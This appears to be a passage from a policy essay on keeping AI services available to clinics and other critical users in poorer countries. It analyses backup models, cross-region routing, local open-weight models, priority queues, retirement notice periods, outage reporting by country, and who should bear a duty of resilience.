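The main cost is spare chips. To survive the loss of one of n equal regions, a provider needs n/(n − 1) times the capacity it uses at its peak. That is twice as much with two regions and 25% more with five. Some of the spare capacity already exists, because chips that are busy during the American working day are less busy during the American night, when it is morning in Nairobi.

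Anthropic's API spreads requests in this way by default. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, customers can restrict processing to the US, but this costs 10% more for current models. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* describes a similar service for models that Amazon hosts. That service costs about 10% less than keeping requests within one part of the world. Customers therefore pay less for the more resilient option, unless a data residency rule stops them from using it.

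Amazon's platform for AI models also opened in its Cape Town region in South Africa in November 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available in additional Regions* (2025). AWS's *Scale AI in South Africa using Amazon Bedrock global cross-Region inference* explains that requests made in Cape Town to Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models go to whichever regions have capacity. A South African firm that uses these models through the Cape Town region may therefore still need a working cable to another continent.

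Some parts of these services stay in one place. AWS checks permissions and keeps logs in the region where the customer makes the request, so a fault there could presumably block requests even if the model is still running elsewhere. Anthropic currently stores its API customers' workspace data only in the US.

The best evidence that other copies of a model would help comes from Microsoft. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, examined 156 serious incidents in the company's AI-serving system between April and June 2025. About 60% began in the software that runs the models, mostly as timeouts or overloads. Of all the incidents, 96% affected only one endpoint, the address where one deployment of a model receives requests, so another deployment could often have taken over.

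Ranganathan and colleagues give an example in which switching to another region or endpoint restored service faster. But rerouting was the main remedy in only seven of the 156 incidents, and they describe spare chips as the limiting factor when machines fail. In May 2025, a quarter of incidents took more than about 49 hours to resolve, although customers may have had trouble for only part of that time.

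### A smaller model as a backup

If a large model doesn't answer within a few seconds, software can send the request to a smaller one. This helps when the large model's software crashes, when the provider runs short of chips or when somebody withdraws the model. Small models need much less computing per request. If one needs a twentieth as much, enough spare capacity for all the large model's traffic would add about 5% to the computing bill.

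Anthropic already switches models automatically when its safety filters block a request to Claude Fable 5, one of its most advanced models. It tells the user and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A provider could use the same mechanism to switch to a smaller model in an outage. A clinic would need to know which model had answered, since the smaller one might miss more mistakes or raise more false alarms.

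The benefit of a backup depends on whether it fails at the same time as the main model. If each is available for a fraction a of the year and they fail independently, at least one is available for the fraction

A = 1 − (1 − a)²

A model that is available 99.5% of the time, about the level of Claude's API in the summer of 2026, is down for 43.8 hours a year. If a service can switch between two such models and they fail independently, at least one is available 1 − 0.005² = 99.9975% of the time, which leaves about 13 minutes of downtime a year.

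Now suppose a shared cause, such as a failed login system, stops both models for a fraction s of the year. Each works for a fraction b of the remaining time, so a = (1 − s)b, and the formula becomes

A = (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − b)²]

The table keeps each model's total downtime at 43.8 hours and changes only how much of it comes from the shared cause.

| Share of downtime with a shared cause | Hours a year with neither model | Hours saved by the backup |
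|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 43.6 |
| 4% | 2.0 | 41.8 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 39.2 |
| 50% | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| All | 43.8 | 0 |

If 10% of the downtime has a shared cause, the backup loses only about 10% of its benefit, so it is still well worth having. But a hospital that assumed the two models fail independently would prepare for 13 minutes a year with neither model, when the actual time would be 21 times as long, more than four and a half hours.

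The 4% row is based on Microsoft's incidents, six of which affected more than one endpoint. It may be too optimistic, because incidents that spread can last longer than those that don't. Two models from the same company also share its accounts, network and often data centres.

A legal order can also make services fail on several clouds at once. The US order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 covered foreign nationals everywhere and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including customers who used them through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft. Customers with accounts on all three clouds would still have lost both models, but they could have switched to another Claude model.

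### Models that run on a clinic's own computer

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. A model with 8 billion weights stored at 4 bits each takes up about 4 gigabytes, which a good laptop can handle. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025, and the smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

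A downloaded model keeps working through cable breaks, cloud faults and the provider's own outages, as long as the laptop running it has power. Suppose a clinic's internet connection and its AI provider's API are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently. The clinic's AI tool would be down for 87 hours a year. A second provider would prevent 43 of those hours but couldn't help when the connection failed. A local model on a laptop that works 99% of the time would prevent 86, if its failures were unrelated to the others.

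The local model will probably be weaker. If it is half as useful as the online one, those 86 hours are worth about 43 hours of full service, the same as the second provider would add. The better choice depends mainly on the quality of the local model and of the clinic's connection, and the clinic can test both. With a local model, the clinic also has to update it when treatment guidelines change, and nobody at the provider will notice if it starts giving bad advice.

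The civil-society group Access Now argues in *Artificial Insecurity* that a small model with a narrow purpose is sometimes the best tool, and that open models can leave users less dependent on a few companies. Some fallbacks don't need AI. For example, a printed list of danger signs in children works during any outage.

### Priority when chips are short

AI companies already handle some customers' requests first. Mistral's *Priority Tier* describes how the French AI company processes eligible requests before others when load is high. OpenAI charges extra per token (a piece of a word) for what it now calls Fast mode. Priority depends on payment or a contract, not on what happens to people if a request fails.

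Giving clinics and aid agencies priority would barely reduce service for other users because there are so few clinics and aid agencies. Suppose a provider gets 1,000 requests, five of them from clinics and aid agencies, and can answer only 800. If it answers those five first, the chance that any other request is answered falls from 80% to 79.9%. The reduction would be larger if more users had priority, as in the earlier example of guaranteed service for European banks.

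A priority queue only helps if some of the service is still running, and the provider has to check who belongs in it. One precedent is the US Telecommunications Service Priority programme for telephone service. Hospitals and emergency call centres can register with the government, and phone companies must then repair their lines first.

### Notice before a model disappears

Providers regularly retire old models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Retiring a model frees chips for new ones. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its released models for as long as the company exists. It could therefore bring a retired model back, but customers can't download the weights.

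Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. The company gave about six months for some models in 2025, but 60 to 62 days for every retirement it has announced in 2026. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three for specialised versions and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Safety or legal concerns can shorten these periods.

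Yet OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4o, which AI Consult used in its published study, would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. OpenAI gives no reason in its schedule for the shorter period. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after the shutdown date.

Customers who use a model through another company may get less notice before it is retired. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts other developers' models, gives 14 days. Anthropic warns that Amazon's model platform and one of Google's set their own retirement dates.

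Two weeks is too short for a clinic to test a replacement properly. If a doctor checks a new model's advice on 1,000 old cases and spends ten minutes on each, the work takes 167 hours, or about four weeks full-time. Sixty days is enough if a doctor is free to start at once. Six months also leaves time to fix any problems the doctor finds.

### Outage reports by country

OpenAI's and Anthropic's public status pages list incidents by product, not by country. A report for each country could show how many requests arrived each hour compared with a normal hour, and what share of them failed. Suppose a provider normally gets 10,000 requests an hour from Tanzania. If 9,500 arrive and half fail, the fault is probably the provider's. If only 400 arrive and all succeed, the cause is more likely a cable break, a power cut or an internet shutdown.

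A central bank or health ministry could use such reports to decide whether to pay for a second cable or a second AI provider, though the reports wouldn't shorten an outage in progress. They would miss some users, because a Kenyan app that sends requests from a server in Virginia would count as American. Providers could let customers label requests with the user's country. They could also publish percentages instead of totals and leave out countries with very few customers, whose use might otherwise be easy to identify.

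The reports should be inexpensive to produce, since providers already log requests and errors. Providers' main reason not to publish them is probably that bad figures could drive customers away.

### Grounds for a duty

A provider controls risks that its customers can't see. It decides where a model runs, how many spare chips to keep and when to change the software. On 3 September 2026, a firm using Grok as its backup for Claude could not easily have known that both probably relied on the same site in Memphis. This is a strong argument for telling customers about shared causes of failure, even if the provider owes them nothing else.

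Providers also invite people to rely on them. Someone who offers to drive a neighbour to hospital every week may later stop, but shouldn't do so without warning on the morning of an appointment. This supports a duty to give notice before ending a service, but not a duty to provide it for ever. The duty to give notice is clearest where the provider helped to build the tool, as OpenAI did with AI Consult. It is weaker where a clinic builds something on a standard API without telling the provider.

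Profit is a weaker basis for a duty, since a baker profits from selling bread without taking on a duty to feed the town. But if a provider saves money by running with few spare chips, and its customers face longer outages as a result, it seems fair that some of the savings should pay for protection.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the costs of accidents should often fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose 5,000 small organisations would each spend $600 on software that switches between models, or $3 million in total. If the provider can build the same thing once for $500,000, it should do so. By the same reasoning, a clinic is responsible for its own power cuts, because it can buy a battery and the provider can't supply its electricity.

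Whether an AI outage harms patients is less clear. If a clinic that had no AI tool last year loses its new one for a day, its patients are no worse off than last year's. But if the clinic has cut staff or its clinicians have got out of practice, the outage leaves patients with worse care than they had before the tool arrived. The case for a duty therefore gets stronger as people come to depend on the service. It is already strong for a cloud region that runs a country's payments, but still fairly weak for AI in most poor countries. AI Consult itself made no measurable difference to patients' short-term health.

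The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give this argument some official support, although they aren't legally binding. Under the principles, companies should avoid causing or contributing to human rights harms, and try to prevent harms directly linked to their services through business partners. An outage that keeps a patient from treatment could be either kind of harm, depending on what the provider did and what the clinic failed to prepare. A company that can't deal with every risk at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible, which puts a clinic ahead of an office that needs help with its emails.

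Governments go further with services that nearly everyone needs. Under universal service rules, EU countries must ensure that consumers can get affordable broadband good enough for tasks such as online banking. If this puts an unfair burden on a company, the government can compensate the company from public funds or spread the cost across the industry. A similar rule for chatbots would be premature in countries where few people use them, but governments could use the same cost-sharing method to fund a backup for health or payment services.

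A narrower approach treats only some uses as critical infrastructure. Baldoni and Di Luna (2025), in *Sovereignty in the digital era*, call a technology critical if it is essential to a country's economic stability and national security, and they include cloud computing and AI. But a cloud region can run both a payment ledger and a video game, so it makes more sense to attach duties to the ledger than to everything the region hosts.

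### Objections to a duty

Better protection could raise prices and shut out the poorest users. The danger is serious if the law demands very high availability for everybody, because a provider might then leave small markets. Most of the measures above would cost much less. Routing requests worldwide is already cheaper for customers than the alternative, and giving priority to a few clinics has almost no effect on other customers. If a backup model adds 5% to the bill, a clinic that spends $200 a month pays $10 more. Even that may be too much for some, so the provider could waive it for small health customers and recover the money from larger ones.

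Providers could also reply that a clinic or bank should plan its own fallback, and they would be largely right. The clinic knows which patients can't wait, and only its managers can decide whether to keep enough staff to work without AI. But the clinic can't plan well without knowing which of its possible backups share a data centre, so its duty to plan depends on providers meeting their duty to tell it.

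Governments are mainly responsible for cables, electricity and the supply of cash. In the earlier Penda example, a poor internet connection led to far more diagnostic errors than API downtime did, so improving the connection should usually come first. Still, under the UN principles, a company's responsibility doesn't depend on whether the state meets its own obligations, and bad cables don't excuse a provider that withdraws a model at two weeks' notice.

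A harder objection is that private companies shouldn't decide which countries matter most. A company that put Sudan ahead of Spain would be making a political choice without a mandate. But a queue based on payment also ranks people and tends to favour rich countries. Providers could avoid ranking countries by prioritising certain uses, such as emergency care, under the same published rules everywhere. Health ministries and aid bodies could propose which organisations qualify, with outside checks to stop a government from adding its police or the ruling party's offices.

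A duty to stay online could discourage a company from stopping an unsafe model. If a model starts recommending adult doses for children, the company should switch it off, but a fine for downtime would penalize it for doing so. The duty should therefore be to keep the function available rather than any particular model. A provider could then stop the dangerous model and send requests to an older one that it has tested separately.

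The conflict remains if the older model has the same flaw or a government orders the provider to stop everything. In either case the service has to stop, and the clinic needs a fallback that the provider doesn't control. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the settlement between Anthropic and the US administration as a "fragile truce", so more such government orders are possible. An exemption for safety should require the provider to explain its decision soon afterwards. Otherwise the provider could describe an ordinary shortage of chips as a safety measure.

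### Dividing the work around an AI-assisted clinic

Consider a hypothetical group of 15 clinics in Nairobi with a tool like AI Consult. The table suggests who should do what.

| | Before a failure | During a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prepares a backup model, lists the causes that could stop both, and gives six months' notice of retirements | Switches models, labels the answers and reports the failure by country |
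| Cloud company | Tells customers which regions and control planes their service needs | Gives the clinic's software supplier the same updates as a large bank |
| Clinic group | Keeps paper checklists and a tested local model, and practises without AI | Shows clinicians that the check isn't running, and saves the notes |
| Government | Sets rules for sending patient data abroad in an emergency, and improves power and network routes | Uses powers it has agreed in advance, and tells clinics how long the problem may last |
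| Donor | Pays for backups, testing and staff time as part of the grant | Lets the clinics spend money on extra staff |

Saving the notes matters because the clinics can send them to the tool when it returns. If a note triggers a serious warning, a nurse can phone the patient that evening. This late check doesn't help patients who needed emergency treatment or have no phone.

By the earlier estimate for Penda, a day of practising without the tool would itself lead to about four more visits with a diagnostic error at each clinic. The group should therefore practise at one clinic at a time, on a quiet day, and recheck the notes afterwards.

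Stark and Wilkie recommend contracts that require suppliers to report incidents and help keep services running. The parties also need to agree beforehand who has the authority to act. The clinics could name one manager who may switch, without calling a meeting, to a second provider that the health ministry or data protection authority has already approved.

The government also has to think about suppliers that no clinic can influence. Baldoni and Di Luna treat having several providers to choose from as the basic protection against losing access, and note that this takes money and long-term political commitment. They add that encryption can protect data from a foreign supplier, but guarding against the supplier stopping its service is harder. An open-weight model on a machine in Kenya would give some protection against an American order to cut off service, which a second American provider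 would not.

A donor can pay for much of the clinics' share. At assumed prices, 15 laptops at $1,000 each that last four years would cost $3,750 a year, and a second mobile connection for each clinic at $20 a month would cost $3,600 a year. Testing a new model would take 167 hours of a doctor's time, which costs about $2,500 at $15 an hour. If the donor can afford only one of these, the second connection is probably the best choice, because it also keeps patient records and mobile payments working.
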